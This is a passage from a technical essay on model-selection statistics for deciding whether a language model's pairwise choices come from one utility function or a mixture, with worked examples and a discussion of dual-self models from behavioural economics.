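Chawla and colleagues reject a single ordering because win rates violate strong transitivity, but a continuous spread can also violate it. Suppose the horse is always 1 point better than the donkey, the donkey and the kayak are equal on average, and the taste for animals varies between answers by the bell curve above. The horse then beats the donkey 73% of the time and the donkey beats the kayak 50% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the horse to beat the kayak at least 73% of the time, but it does so only 65% of the time. Two classes with a taste for animals of 1.54 and −1.54 give the same three rates, so we can't distinguish types from a spread with these data.

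A majority cycle would help tell distinct types from a continuous spread. Normally distributed tastes can't produce one, even if they are correlated across options, but a mixture of three rankings can. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle, in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 items contain 19,600 triples, so some cycles will occur by chance, and a continuous distribution with several peaks could produce them too.

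A direct test would give each option i an average score m(i) and a loading a(i), and set its score on a given occasion to m(i) + a(i)z, where z is random. If z takes two values, this is exactly a mixture of two Bradley–Terry components. If z is normal, it is a mixed logit with one varying taste. With 50 options, the two-valued version has 99 free parameters and the normal version has 98, because only the two-valued version needs a class weight. If the two-valued version did not predict new answers better, there would be no reason to speak of two utility functions.

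No one appears to have published a comparison of distinct types with a continuous spread for a language model. Chawla and colleagues' main result is that a mixture predicts better than one Bradley–Terry component. They list correlated noise as a rival explanation, and a varying taste shared by several options would produce such noise. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues has a continuous spread but no shared taste, so a draw that raises the utility of the horse doesn't change that of the donkey. Reusens and colleagues rejected the mixed logit without fitting one.

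## How should the number of utility functions be chosen?

Statisticians compare models of different sizes either by adding a flexibility penalty to each model's misfit or by scoring each model on data they did not use to fit it. These methods can lead to different conclusions about a language model's choices, even in a very small example.

Suppose a language model follows Condorcet's cycle. It picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot, and the parrot over the horse, each at a rate of exactly 2/3, in 100 answers per pair. Every option wins equally often overall, so the best Bradley–Terry scores are all equal and predict 0.5 for each pair. The log-likelihood of the 300 answers is 300 × ln 0.5, or −207.9. A mixture of three Bradley–Terry components, one for each ranking in the cycle, approaches rates of 2/3 as its scores grow, and its log-likelihood approaches −191.0. Twice the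 gain, the scale the standard tests use, is 34.0.

### AIC, BIC and ICL

Three common criteria add a penalty to −2 ln L̂, where L̂ is the highest likelihood the model can reach. A lower total is better.

AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L̂ + k ln n

ICL = BIC − 2 Σᵢ Σ_c τ(i,c) ln τ(i,c)

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of observations, and τ(i,c) is the probability, after fitting, that component c produced observation i.

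*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) groups AIC with cross-validation, because both estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data. For language-model choices, the new data are new answers to the same pairs. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over a prior distribution for the parameters. In many settings BIC is also consistent, meaning that the chance of selecting the smallest true model approaches one as the data grow. AIC is not consistent, because it prefers a regular model with one superfluous parameter to the smaller model about 16% of the time, however large the sample.

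The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a penalty for uncertainty about which component produced each observation. A mixture scores better when an analyst can tell from a single observation which component produced it, so choosing by ICL can rule out a mixture that predicts well.

| Model | Parameters | −2 ln L̂ | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry utility | 2 | 415.9 | 419.9 | 427.3 | 427.3 |
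| Three Bradley–Terry components | 8 | 381.9 | 397.9 | 427.5 | 704.8 |
| A separate win rate for each pair | 3 | 381.9 | 387.9 | 399.0 | 399.0 |

The mixture has six more parameters than the single utility. The AIC penalty for them is 12, much less than the 34.0 gain in fit, so AIC favours the mixture. The BIC penalty is 6 × ln 300, or 34.2, so BIC favours the single utility by 0.2. With 101 answers per pair instead of 100, BIC would favour the mixture too. With 200 per pair, BIC would clearly favour the mixture, because the gain doubles to 68.0 while the penalty rises only to 38.4.

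The mixture uses eight parameters to fit three win rates, which is a warning sign. The model in the last row of the table has no utilities, only a list of win rates, and it fits as well as the mixture with fewer parameters. The data are therefore evidence against a single Bradley–Terry utility function, but not for three components in particular. The mixture's gain also depends on the baseline. A Thurstonian model that gives the parrot a very large variance can match the rate for the horse and the kayak exactly and leave the other two pairs at 0.5. Against that model, the mixture's doubled gain falls to 22.7.

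ICL rejects the mixture by a wide margin. If the language model picks the horse over the kayak, two of the three rankings could have produced that answer, with equal probability, which leaves an uncertainty of ln 2 about which one did. Two thirds of all answers are ambiguous like this, so ICL adds a penalty of 277 to BIC over the whole data set. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of answers and always exceeds the gain in fit, so collecting more single answers would not change the result.

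Grouping the answers by conversation would change this result. If one ranking governs all three answers in a conversation, those answers identify the ranking, so the penalty for uncertainty about which ranking applies disappears. For 100 such conversations, −2 ln L̂ is 219.7 for the mixture and remains 415.9 for the single utility function. All three criteria then favour the mixture by a large margin.

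### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the doubled gain is larger than chance would produce if the smaller model were true. In regular problems, the doubled gain then follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. With six extra parameters, the 5% threshold is 12.6.

This result assumes that the true parameter values are unique and lie inside the permitted range. Neither holds when an analyst fits two components to choices that come from one. According to *CliPS* (2026), a surplus component can either have zero weight and arbitrary scores, or duplicate another component and share its weight. In the first case, the weight is at the edge of its range and the data provide no information about the scores. In the second, the weights of the two copies can be any pair that adds up to the right total. Infinitely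 many sets of parameter values therefore fit equally well, and the quadratic approximation behind the chi-square distribution fails.

With three options, some mixture of three Bradley–Terry components can match any win rates close to those of a single Bradley–Terry model. If a single utility function is correct, the mixture is therefore as flexible near the true rates as a model with a separate rate for each pair, which has one more parameter than the single utility. In large samples, the doubled gain then follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom rather than six, and the correct threshold is 3.84. The observed value of 34.0 also passes the higher threshold for six degrees of freedom, but a value of 8 would pass only the correct one.

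No fixed threshold for the gain in fit from an extra component works in general. Drton and Plummer note that for mixtures of normal distributions with unrestricted parameters, the gain grows without bound, increasing with ln ln n, where n is the number of observations. For models of categorical answers, such as latent-class models, the distribution of the gain converges as the data grow. That distribution depends on the true parameters, so no table of thresholds covers every case.

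Analysts can simulate the distribution with a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit the single-utility model and the mixture to the real answers, and record the doubled gain.
2. Use the fitted single-utility model to generate an artificial data set with the same pairs and the same number of answers per pair.
3. Fit both models to the artificial data and record the doubled gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 99 times.
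5. Count how many artificial gains are at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

If none of the 99 artificial gains reaches the real one, the p-value is 0.01. The method needs 100 mixture fits, each with many random starting points, which takes a lot of computation for 50 options and five components. Using fewer starting points on the artificial data saves time but understates the artificial gains, so the test rejects the single utility too often. A rejection also rules out only the model used to simulate the artificial answers. If that was a Bradley–Terry model, unequal noise across options could produce a small p-value without a second utility function.

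### What BIC should charge for a surplus component

The same redundancy undermines the usual justification for BIC. In a regular model with d parameters, the log marginal likelihood is about ln L̂ − (d/2) ln n, and BIC is this quantity multiplied by −2. Sumio Watanabe's theory of singular models, the class that includes mixtures, replaces the formula with

ln (marginal likelihood) ≈ ln L̂ − λ ln n + (m − 1) ln ln n,

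where λ is called the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. Under the usual smooth priors λ is at most d/2, and it is often smaller when the data come from a simpler model. A surplus component wastes little probability on bad predictions, because many combinations of its parameters give exactly the right distribution.

Drton and Plummer give an example where λ is known, a mixture of two normal distributions that both have variance 1. The model has three parameters (two means and a weight). λ is 3/2, as BIC assumes, if the data come from two components, and 3/4 if they come from one. Drton and Plummer checked this by computing marginal likelihoods for simulated samples of 50 to 100 observations and plotting twice their logarithm against ln n. The slope was −2.98 for data from two components (the theoretical value is −3) and −1.62 for data from one (the theoretical value is −1.5). A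 model with a single component has one parameter, and its λ is 1/2. When the data come from one component, a Bayesian calculation therefore penalizes adding a second by (3/4 − 1/2) ln n on the log-likelihood scale, while BIC penalizes it by (3/2 − 1/2) ln n, four times as much. In practice, BIC tends to select too few components from small samples.

Part of the excess is easy to remove. For singular models, analysts usually count the dimension of the set of distributions a model can produce, not the number of its parameters. In the cycle example, the set of win rates has three dimensions for the mixture and two for the single utility. BIC should then add ln 300, or 5.7, for the mixture instead of 34.2, which makes it agree with AIC. They disagreed only because the count included parameters that had no effect on the win rates. For larger sets of options, an analyst can find the dimension numerically,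 as the highest rank of the matrix of derivatives of the win rates with respect to the parameters.

Learning coefficients would give a better penalty, but they depend on the true number of components, which the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC averages the penalties that would be right if each smaller model were true, weighted by how well the data support each one. It needs only the maximised likelihoods and the learning coefficients, or upper bounds on the coefficients when their exact values are unknown.

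The singular BIC was tested on simulated mixtures of binomial distributions, which resemble repeated choice data. Each observation counted the successes in 30 trials, much as one might count how often a language model picks a given option when asked the same question 30 times in a conversation. The mixture had four equally likely components, with success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Over 200 simulations at each of three sample sizes, the singular BIC found the four components with less data than the ordinary BIC needed. However, for latent-class models with many parameters per component, such as Bradley–Terry mixtures over 50 options, the result can depend substantially on the prior distribution.

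### Description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978, treats a statistical model as a way to compress data. An answer to which the model assigns probability p takes −ln p nats to transmit (one nat is 1.44 bits). A model that predicts the answers well shortens this part of the message, but the message must also describe the model. The principle selects the model with the shortest total message.

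In a two-part code, the sender transmits the fitted parameters and then the answers encoded with them. Each parameter needs only as much precision as the data can support, which takes about ½ ln n nats for n answers. The total length is about half of BIC, so a two-part code has the same problem with redundant parameters.

In this framework, a latent class adds to the message because the sender must name the class that produced an answer. With three equally likely rankings, that takes ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and the answer then follows from the ranking with no further nats. Without the mixture, each answer is a coin flip and takes 0.69 nats. Naming a class for every answer therefore lengthens the message. The mixture shortens it only if the same class produces at least two choices, which would take 1.39 nats as coin flips.

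The sender can also encode each answer without naming the component, using the mixture's overall rate of 2/3. This takes 0.64 nats on average, 0.06 less than encoding it as a coin flip. The difference between 1.10 and 0.64 is the average uncertainty about the component, which is the quantity ICL adds to BIC. BIC can therefore favor a mixture because its combined win rates predict the answers well, while ICL also penalizes uncertainty about which component produced each answer. A research team needs only the combined rates to claim that its language model switches between utility functions from answer to answer, but it has to meet ICL's stricter standard to claim that particular answers came from particular utility functions.

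Prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential", avoids sending parameters. The sender and receiver use the same rule to predict each answer from the earlier ones, and update the prediction when the answer arrives. For the horse against the kayak, a simple rule predicts that the horse wins with probability (wins + 1) / (answers + 2). The first answer adds 0.69 nats to the code length because the prediction starts at 0.5. A model with many parameters predicts early answers poorly, which lengthens the code, so its parameters don't have to be counted. A component that duplicates another doesn't lengthen the code, because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

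Normalised maximum likelihood uses the best-fitting parameters for the data at hand, then divides by a constant so that the probabilities of all possible data sets sum to one:

P(D) = P(D | θ̂(D)) / Σ P(D′ | θ̂(D′)), summed over every data set D′ of the same size.

Here θ̂(D) is the set of parameters that fits D best. A model that could have fitted almost any data set has a large denominator, which makes its code longer. The table applies all of these codes to the 20 invented answers, in which the horse beat the kayak 15 times.

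| Code | Length in nats |
|---|---|
| Every answer as a coin flip | 13.86 |
| Two-part, with a fitted win rate (approximate) | 12.74 |
| Prequential, with the rule above | 12.69 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 13.09 |

The three codes with an adjustable win rate are each 0.8 to 1.2 nats shorter than the coin-flip code, which is modest evidence that the language model isn't indifferent between the two options.

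Normalised maximum likelihood also solves the problem of the eight parameters. For 100 answers to one pair, a free win rate has a denominator of about 13.2, which adds 2.6 nats to the message, so three free win rates add 7.7. A mixture of rankings can't fit any data set better than three free rates can, so its denominator is no larger, and its message for the cyclic data takes at most 191.0 + 7.7 = 198.7 nats. The single utility needs at least 207.9 nats before any penalty for its own two parameters. The mixture's message is therefore shorter by at least 9 nats, at a sample size where the BIC with eight parameters favoured the single utility. With 50 options, summing over all possible data sets is infeasible, so analysts would have to approximate the denominator or use prequential coding.

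A description should also include the information needed to identify the selected model. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 526 candidate utility functions on people's choices between ways of splitting money, penalising complexity, and selected one with seven parameters. Identifying one of 526 equally likely formulas takes ln 526, or 6.3 nats, which AIC and BIC omit. The same applies to a researcher who tries several noise distributions, several priors and one to five components and then reports the best combination.

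### Predicting answers outside the fit

With held-out prediction, the analyst fits each model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. No penalty for extra parameters is necessary, because a model that has fitted noise will predict the held-out answers badly. The analyst still has to choose a scoring rule and decide which answers to hold out.

Log loss is −ln p for each answer, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. Squared error is (q − y)², where q is the probability the model gave the first option, and y is 1 if that option won and 0 if it lost. Both reward accurate probabilities, unlike the percentage of majority answers predicted correctly. They weight mistakes differently. The table gives the average excess of each measure over a perfect prediction.

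| True win rate | Predicted win rate | Excess log loss | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.008 | 0.0036 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.041 | 0.0004 |

The second mistake is five times as bad as the first by log loss, but about a tenth as bad by squared error. Language models answer many questions the same way nearly every time, so a comparison by log loss can depend mostly on rare surprises in those pairs. In a mixture, a component with a small weight and unusual scores keeps predictions from getting too close to 1. A single utility with a 4% rate of random answering would do the same, lowering a prediction of 0.999 to 0.98. Comparing a mixture with a single utility that allows no random answers therefore gives the mixture an advantage even if there is only one utility function.

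The first mistake in the table, the misfit from the 70/30 example of two opposed rankings, is small compared with the randomness of individual answers, so it takes about 960 held-out answers for the difference in log loss to reach two standard errors. Thousands of answers spread over many pairs can be enough if the misfit is of similar size across pairs.

What the analyst holds out determines which claim the test supports.

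| Held-out answers | Claim under test |
|---|---|
| Some of the answers to every pair | The fitted win rates are accurate |
| Every answer to some pairs | Scores from other pairs determine the missing win rates |
| Most comparisons involving some options | A few comparisons place a new option correctly in every component |
| Every answer under some prompts or contexts | The same utility functions apply under other wordings, with the same weights |
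| Later answers in some conversations | The component that produced the earlier answers persists |

The least demanding test holds out some of the answers to every pair. With enough answers, a plain list of observed win rates will predict the rest well, so this test can show that a single utility function fits poorly but not that a mixture is right. Holding out entire pairs is more demanding, because a list of win rates can't predict a missing pair, while utility scores fitted to the other pairs can.

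In the cycle, the result depends on which answers the analyst holds out. Suppose the analyst fits both models to the horse against the kayak and the kayak against the parrot, and holds out the parrot against the horse. The single-utility model multiplies the two odds of 2 to 1 and predicts that the horse will beat the parrot 80% of the time. The horse wins only a third of the time, so the model's average log loss is 1.15, much worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. Mixtures of rankings that fit the first two pairs can give any rate from 0 to 2/3 for the parrot over the horse, so the mixture's prediction would depend on the prior distribution or the algorithm's starting point. If the analyst instead held out a fifth of the answers to all three pairs, the mixture would predict rates near 2/3 and have an average log loss of 0.64.

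Holding out options is harder when each option has its own score, because the fit gives no score to an option left out of the data. The analyst has to supply a few comparisons for each new option or use a model that scores options from their attributes, like the logit that Reusens and colleagues fitted to hotel rooms. A mixture needs more comparisons than a single utility function to place a new option, because the option needs a score in every component.

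Predicting answers under held-out prompts and contexts is the most demanding test of whether utility functions are stable. When a language model's ranking depends on the framing, pooled answers look like a mixture, so two components will predict randomly held-out answers better than one. But if the analyst fits the models only to questions framed as news articles, the one- and two-component models will both fail to predict answers to questions framed as school essays. Random splits can also leak information. When several answers follow the same sampled passage of reasoning, they all belong on the same side of the split, except in the test of persistence, where the earlier answers are meant to inform the prediction.

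### More data can mean more components

With enough answers, BIC will favor adding another component to correct any misfit, however small. Twice the log-likelihood gain from a better-fitting model grows in proportion to the number of answers, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. This matters more for language models than for surveys, which run out of respondents, because researchers can sample a model for as long as they can pay for it.

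Suppose a language model has one utility function, with normally distributed noise of equal size for every option. It chooses the horse over the kayak 75% of the time, the kayak over the parrot 75% of the time, and the horse over the parrot 91.1% of the time. An analyst who assumes logistic noise expects 90% for the last pair, because odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. An equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry components matches all three rates. In both components the horse scores 1.165 and the parrot −1.165, while the kayak scores 0.51 in one and −0.51 in the other. At around 14,000 answers per pair, BIC favours this mixture over the single Bradley–Terry model if the penalty counts only the one extra dimension. The analyst would then report two utility functions that differ in the value of the kayak, although the language model has only one and the analyst's error was assuming the wrong noise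 distribution.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves a general version of this for Bayesian mixtures whose prior allows any number of components. If the assumed form of the components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any given number of components tends to zero as the data grow, and the estimated number increases without limit. If the prior sets a maximum, the estimate typically settles there. So when a fit selects the largest number of components the analyst allowed, the assumed form may be wrong.

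Cai and colleagues also fitted mixtures of normal distributions to simulated samples of 50 to 10,000 observations. When the data came from normal components, the posterior concentrated on the true number of components as the sample grew. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the posterior kept shifting to higher numbers. The same happened when only 1% of otherwise normal data was replaced with Laplace draws. In gene measurements from mouse brain cells, a subset of 100 cells gave the accepted number of cell types, and larger subsets gave more.

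Their theorem doesn't transfer directly to pairwise choices. It assumes that each mixture distribution comes from only one set of components, which single pairwise answers often don't guarantee. It also assumes that mixtures can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired. A finite set of pairs has only finitely many win rates to match, so the number of useful components is limited. With 50 options and 1,225 win rates, the limit is probably far above five, so a mixture could still gain many components that only correct the noise distribution.

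Some analysts try to avoid choosing a number by fitting a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model with infinitely many potential components. Each new observation joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α, the concentration parameter. The number of clusters is not a reliable estimate of the number of components. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, applied the model to data from a single normal distribution, with the shape and variance of the components correctly specified, and proved that the posterior probability of exactly one cluster tends to zero as the sample grows.

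This happens because there are n ways to put one of n observations in a cluster by itself. Together, these partitions have a prior probability of at least the same order as the single cluster, and moving one ordinary observation hardly changes the likelihood. The posterior therefore always gives some probability to tiny extra clusters. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) extends the result to essentially all discrete distributions, including the binomial and multinomial, which describe repeated choices. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the theorem to other Bayesian mixtures.

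These proofs hold α fixed. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, showed that giving α a prior distribution can restore consistency, because the posterior for α then moves towards zero as data accumulate. Their main theorem requires components so far apart that they never produce the same observation. Bradley–Terry components don't meet that condition, because with finite scores each can produce any answer. Miller and Harrison recommended a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components, which is consistent if the components have the right form. They warned that misspecification would probably make this method inconsistent too, and Cai and colleagues later proved that it does.

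At realistic sample sizes, selection methods can choose too few or too many components. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) simulated panel data with three true components. With 50 units, BIC and the likelihood-ratio test often selected two. With 225 units and the wrong error distribution, the test selected four components more often than it did with the right distribution, and AIC overestimated the number more than BIC or the test did. *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) used BIC and ICL on samples of 200. When outliers contaminated the data, models with normal errors tended to select too many components, whereas models with more flexible error distributions usually selected the correct two. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) proposes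 measuring each component's misfit separately, so that a method can recover the true number even when every component is slightly wrong.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, fitted latent-class models with one to five classes to data on a million fictional Korean people whose life stories an AI system had written. The data recorded whether each story mentioned each of five activities, such as watching online video or reading e-books. Even with a million observations, they could not identify a six-class model, because it has 35 parameters and five yes-or-no indicators give only 31 independent proportions.

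| Class added | Gain in log-likelihood | Gain per story, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 7,742 | 0.0077 |
| Third | 4,268 | 0.0043 |
| Fourth | 398 | 0.0004 |
| Fifth | 15 | 0.00002 |

An adjusted likelihood-ratio test gave p < 0.001 for every added class, including the fifth. AIC favoured five classes and BIC four. Song and Hong had decided before the analysis not to add a class because of sample size or p-values alone, and to require that it show a new combination of activities. The fifth class only split an existing one by how often its stories mentioned video, so they kept four. The number still depended on how they coded the stories. With a narrower list of search terms, BIC was lowest at three classes, and with a broader list it kept falling through five.

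The gain per answer in the last column stays roughly constant as the sample grows, while a p-value shrinks. The mixture for Condorcet's cycle gains 0.057 nats per answer over the single utility. The mixture of the two components that disagreed about kayaks gains about 0.00013, more than 400 times less. A researcher could set a minimum gain per answer before sampling the language model. Collecting more answers would then make the estimate more precise without making it easier to justify another utility function.

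## Do the two selves of behavioural economics amount to two utility functions?

Economists have built two-self models of people since the late 1970s. In the best known of them, the two selves together behave like one chooser with a single objective, and their choices need not look like a mixture. This differs from the picture a two-component fit can suggest, in which an impulsive self makes some of the choices and a patient self makes the rest.

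### The planner and the doers

Christmas clubs puzzled economists because people used these savings accounts even though, for many years, they paid no interest. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, argued that savers wanted the restriction on withdrawals as a way to control their own spending. The working paper became Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 article of the same title.

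Their model splits a person who lives for T periods into one planner and T doers. The doer in period t decides how much to consume in that period and gets utility Z_t from that consumption alone. The planner's utility function V(Z₁, …, Z_T) depends on every doer's utility. All the doers share one lifetime budget, so without the planner's restraint the first doer would borrow against future income and spend everything.

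This model has T + 1 utility functions, but they don't alternate in governing the same decision. If the planner had complete control, the person would maximise V within the budget. The interesting cases are those in which control is incomplete or exercising it reduces utility.

Shefrin and Thaler took a distinction between two kinds of purposes from Donald McIntosh, who wrote on the psychology of rational action. Purposes are discontinuous when they change over time. For example, a man may prefer fish for dinner when he shops at three o'clock and meat when he sits down to eat. Purposes are incoherent when a person has two conflicting preference systems at the same moment. A mixture, in which one ranking governs each choice, naturally describes discontinuous purposes but poorly describes the incoherent ones that Shefrin and Thaler wanted to model.

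### How two selves reduce to one maximisation

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the conflict into a game between one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who each live for one period. Both kinds of self get the same utility from what happens in a period. They differ only in that the long-run self also cares about later periods. Each period runs as follows:

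1. The long-run self sees the current state y, such as the person's wealth, and chooses an amount of self-control r, where r = 0 means none.
2. Self-control changes the short-run self's utility from u(y, 0, a) to u(y, r, a) for each possible action a, and lowers it.
3. The short-run self takes the action with the highest utility under the chosen r.
4. The action determines the next state, and a new short-run self takes over.

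Since the short-run self always responds in a predictable way, the long-run self can in effect pick any action, provided it pays for the self-control that the action requires. The cheapest way to bring about action a costs

C(y, a) = u(y, 0, a) − max u(y, r, a),

where the maximum runs over the values of r that lead the short-run self to choose a. Substituting this cost into the long-run self's objective removes both r and the short-run selves. What remains is a problem for a single decision maker, who chooses actions to maximise

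Σ δ^(t−1) [ u(y_t, 0, a_t) − C(y_t, a_t) ],

with δ as the discount factor. Fudenberg and Levine prove that every equilibrium of the game in which the short-run selves respond optimally corresponds to a solution of this problem, and the reverse. The proof assumes that self-control is costly, that enough of it can bring about any action, that utility is continuous, and that the long-run self can break ties at negligible cost. They add that the model describes a single self with two interacting subsystems equally well.

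Whether that single decision maker has one utility function over the options depends on the form of the cost. In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the immediate pleasure given up. Write u(a) for the immediate pleasure of option a, V(a) for its discounted later value, and m for the highest immediate pleasure on the menu. The value of choosing a is then

u(a) + V(a) − γ(m − u(a)) = (1 + γ)u(a) + V(a) − γm.

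The term γm is the same for every option on the menu, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The other two terms add up to one fixed score for each option, with extra weight on immediate pleasure. A model of two selves with a linear cost of control therefore predicts exactly the same choices as a single utility function.

Fudenberg and Levine doubt that the cost of self-control is linear, partly because of an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin. People memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 63% of those who had memorised seven digits took the cake, against 41% of those who had memorised two. With photographs, the rates were 45% and 42%, not a significant difference. Fudenberg and Levine argue that if a memory task makes self-control harder, resisting a stronger temptation should too. That implies a convex cost, one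 that rises faster and faster with the pleasure given up.

If the cost is convex, a single score can no longer describe the choices. In this example, three desserts have these invented values, and the cost is twice the square of the immediate pleasure given up.

| Dessert | Immediate pleasure | Later value | Total before control costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Yogurt | 1 | 7 | 8 |
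| Cake | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When yogurt is the only alternative, the self-control needed to choose fruit lowers fruit's value by 2, to 11, which still beats yogurt at 8. When cake is added to the menu, choosing fruit means resisting the cake, which lowers fruit's value by 8, to 5. Choosing yogurt gives up less pleasure, so its value falls by only 2, to 6, and yogurt wins. Adding cake therefore reverses the choice between fruit and yogurt, even though the cake is not chosen. Fudenberg and Levine give a similar example with broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream, in which the yogurt appeals as a compromise only when the temptation is strong.

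### Alternation, compromise and control

Two motives can combine in at least three ways. Under alternation, one self or the other makes each choice, so the choices come from a mixture of utility functions. Under compromise, every choice maximises a weighted sum of the two motives, which is a single utility function. Economists' collective models of households start from a similar sum of the members' utilities. Under control, one motive determines the choice, but utility falls by an amount that depends on the other options on the menu.

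The dessert values show how far the predictions differ. In the alternation case, a patient self that ranks fruit above yogurt above cake makes 70% of the choices, and an impulsive self with the opposite ranking makes the rest. The compromise case uses the linear cost with γ = 3, which gives fixed scores of 13, 11 and 10. The control case uses the convex cost. The compromise and control cases both halve the scores and then add logit noise.

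| Choice | Alternation | Compromise | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, when offered fruit and yogurt | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| Yogurt, when offered yogurt and cake | 70% | 62% | 73% |
| Fruit, when offered fruit and cake | 70% | 82% | 62% |
| Fruit, when offered all three | 70% | 63% | 31% |
| Yogurt, when offered all three | 0% | 23% | 51% |

Yogurt, the middle option, distinguishes alternating selves from a weighted sum of their utilities. It is neither self's favourite, so alternating selves pick it from the full menu only through noise within each self. A weighted sum gives yogurt a reasonable share of choices, and with other weights or values it could make yogurt the most popular dessert.

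Adding an option to the menu distinguishes the control model from the other two. In the control model, yogurt's share rises from 18% to 51% when cake is added to a menu of fruit and yogurt. Under any distribution over rankings, adding an option can't raise the share of an existing one, so a significant rise would refute every mixture of rankings and every single utility function with independent noise.

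Questions about pairs alone can mislead. The three pairwise rates under control are 0.82, 0.73 and 0.62. Around the cycle they sum to 0.82 + 0.73 + (1 − 0.62) = 1.93, which is within the triangle inequality's limit of 2, so some mixture of rankings reproduces them exactly. They also violate moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires fruit to beat cake at least 73% of the time, because fruit wins only 62% of the time. An analyst with these data would reject both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstonian model, accept a mixture, and report several utility functions, even though the choices came from one objective with a menu-dependent cost.

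Pairwise choices do sometimes reveal the cost. If the later value of fruit falls from 13 to 11, fruit still beats yogurt (9 against 8) and yogurt still beats cake (6 against 4), but cake now beats fruit (4 against 3). With little noise, the choice rates around this cycle sum to nearly 3, while no mixture of rankings can exceed 2.

Compromise gives the same choices from every menu as control with a linear cost, so only a choice between menus can tell them apart. With γ = 3, a restaurant that serves only fruit is worth 13 to the diner. One that serves fruit and cake is worth 7, because the diner still eats the fruit but loses 6 by resisting the cake. The diner would therefore sacrifice up to 6 to avoid seeing the cake, whereas someone who maximises a weighted sum has no reason to shrink a menu. In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer derived this kind of preference for smaller menus from axioms about choices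 between menus, and Fudenberg and Levine show that the linear version of their model fits those axioms while the convex version does not.

A patient self that expected to alternate with an impulsive one would also avoid the second restaurant, where it expects 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 4 = 10.3. But such a diner eats the cake on 30% of visits, while the diner with a control cost and no noise never eats it. A researcher could test a language model the same way by asking it to pick which of two sets of options it will later choose from. I expect the answers would be hard to interpret, because the model's training data may include a lot of advice about removing temptation.

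### Reversals that one objective can produce

Two selves with a single objective can also produce the reversals that psychologists cite as signs of conflicting preferences. Suppose a person can have one extra unit of consumption now or two units next period, with δ = 0.95 and a linear control cost of γ = 1.2. Taking one unit now is worth 1. Waiting is worth 2 × 0.95 − 1.2 = 0.7, where 1.2 is the control cost of making the short-run self forgo the unit on offer, so the person takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are moved one period into the future, neither tempts the current short-run self, so the person compares 0.95 with 1.81 and chooses to wait for the larger one.

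Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also explains this reversal. It multiplies the utility of all future periods by a factor β below one and treats a person as a game among as many selves as there are periods. In this example, β = 1/(1 + γ), or 0.45, gives the same choices as the dual-self model. Fudenberg and Levine find a similar equivalence for how people spend an unexpected sum of cash. The theories' predictions differ elsewhere, since the quasi-hyperbolic game often has several equilibria where the dual-self model has one. Where the theories predict the same choices, those choices are not evidence for one number of selves over another.

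Choices between lotteries give a similar case. In the common-ratio paradox, people prefer a safe prize to a larger, riskier one, but switch to the riskier one when the chance of winning either falls by the same factor. This switch violates expected utility theory. Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, explain it by temptation, which shrinks with the chance of winning. Suppose the riskier lottery is better by 3 before self-control costs, choosing it means giving up 1 unit of expected immediate pleasure, and the self-control cost is four times the square of that amount. The cost of 4 exceeds the advantage of 3, so the person chooses the safe prize. If all the chances are cut to a quarter, the advantage falls to 0.75 and the cost to 0.25, so the person chooses the riskier lottery.

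A convex cost also can't produce the opposite switch, which experimenters rarely observe. Fudenberg and Levine calibrated their model to the median person in several experiments and could account for most of the data with an annual interest rate of 1% to 7%, a short-run coefficient of relative risk aversion of about two, and a short-run self that lives for a day. The fit to the cognitive-load data was very sensitive to the exact parameter values. The model has only one objective, so there are no component weights to estimate.

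Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, report that the standard model's predictions depend too much on the length of a period, so they change when the modeller inserts extra periods in which nothing happens. They fix this by letting the short-run self care somewhat about the future and adding a mental resource that recent self-control depletes. A person's choice then depends on earlier choices as well as on the menu, which would make answers cluster within a session even if the objective never changed.

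### Mixtures of theories in human choices

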